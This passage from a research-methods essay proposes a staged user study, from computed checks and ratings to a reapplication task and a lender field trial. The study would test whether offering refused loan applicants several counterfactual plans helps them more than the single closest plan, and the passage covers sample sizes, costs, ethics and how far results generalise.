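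Adding criteria also makes the shortlist longer, because a plan needs to excel on only one of them to stay. If the criteria were unrelated, about 5 of 59 plans would be undominated with two criteria, 12 with three and 21 with four. Stępka and colleagues argue that too many options make choosing harder, but they tested their approach only with computed metrics and simulated preferences. Researchers still need to find out how many plans applicants can compare and whether they choose well.

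### A loan study from computed checks to reapplication

The following study would test whether giving refused applicants a choice of plans helps them reverse the decision more than giving them only the single closest plan.

| Stage | What happens | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Computed checks | researchers remove plans that can't work | none |
| Pilot | people explain the questions in their own words | 25 |
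| Ratings | people judge 120 plans from four methods | 540 |
| Reapplication task | people revise an application and resubmit it | 1,568 |
| Field trial | real applicants receive different letters | 784 |

The researchers first generate plans for refused applications with four different methods. They discard any plan that would still lead to refusal by the lender's model or a retrained copy of it, and any that changes something the applicant can't, such as age. They keep 30 plans from each method. The total of 120 is more than the 107 needed to detect a correlation of 0.3 with fairly reliable ratings. They also record each plan's proximity, sparsity and distance to the data.

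After the pilot, people who have recently sought credit judge plans written for applicants with similar incomes and jobs. A third of them rate feasibility, a third rate how likely the plan is to work, and a third rate willingness. If ρ is 0.1, each plan needs 36 ratings per question, which comes to 4,320 ratings per question for 120 plans. If each person rates 24 plans, the study needs 180 people per question, or 540 in all. The researchers can then test which metrics predict which kind of rating.

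In the reapplication task, each participant handles one refused applicant. A card lists facts that aren't among the model's inputs, such as whether overtime is available and how soon the applicant needs the money. These facts fit the closest plan for half of the participants and conflict with it for the other half. Participants randomly receive the closest plan, a choice of up to four undominated plans, a list of reason codes, or an uninformative statement. They say how useful they find what they received before learning the result. Then they choose what to change within six imaginary months, and they earn a bonus if the lender's model approves the loan in time.

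With 392 people in each of the four groups, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 40% to 50% between the closest plan and the choice of plans. Detecting a gap as large as the one in Upadhyay and colleagues' third experiment, 72% versus 88%, would take only about 97 people per group. Detecting whether conflicting facts change the advantage of a choice of plans by ten percentage points would take about four times as many people as detecting the advantage itself, so the researchers should treat that result as exploratory.

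If offering a choice of plans works best, a lender can test it on real applicants. The lender randomly picks half of them to get its usual letter, sends the other half a letter with several plans, and counts how many in each group are approved within a year. The results should include everyone who received a letter, because a letter that people throw away has failed too. If 5% of applicants are normally approved within a year, 392 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling to 10%.

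### Cost, ethics and generalisation

Liedeker and colleagues paid participants £2.75 for about 15 minutes, or £11 an hour. At that rate, the pilot would cost £275 with one-hour interviews, the ratings about £2,000 at 20 minutes each, and the reapplication task about £8,600 at 30 minutes each. That totals roughly £11,000 before bonuses, the recruitment website's fees and researchers' salaries. A small research group may not be able to afford that for every new method. But many groups can afford the ratings alone, and other researchers can reuse them if the group publishes the plans and individual answers.

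The field trial is harder because it needs a willing lender and could harm people. No applicant should receive a deliberately empty explanation, so the fair comparison is with the lender's current letter. The lender should promise that, for a fixed period, it will honour the plans it gives applicants, even if it changes its model. Approval can harm someone who can't repay, so the researchers should record missed payments as well as approvals. They should also tell laboratory participants afterwards that the refusal was invented, so that nobody takes it as a judgment of their own finances.

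A common objection to user studies is that their results apply only to the people and tasks in them, and many studies are open to it. Peters and Carman found that 88.2% of the 220 studies they reviewed gave no reason for their sample size, and 68.2% drew conclusions about people or users in general. Their criterion for the second figure was strict, since one sentence with a phrase such as "people prefer" was enough for a paper to count. They found no evidence that studies with broader conclusions had larger samples, but when they excluded the 14 papers without peer review, the quantitative studies with broader conclusions did have larger samples (*p* = 0.027).

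They recommend that researchers justify their sample size, report participants' relevant background, and state how far the results apply, which can be as simple as writing "participants preferred" instead of "people prefer." A larger sample alone won't make the results apply more widely if all the participants are computer science students.

The objection also applies to computed metrics. A proximity score can be calculated exactly for any dataset, but the claim that people find closer plans better needs testing with people in each new setting. A loan study in one country can't establish how patients respond to medical advice. Repeating the loan study with another lender, and then with rental applications, would show which findings hold more widely.
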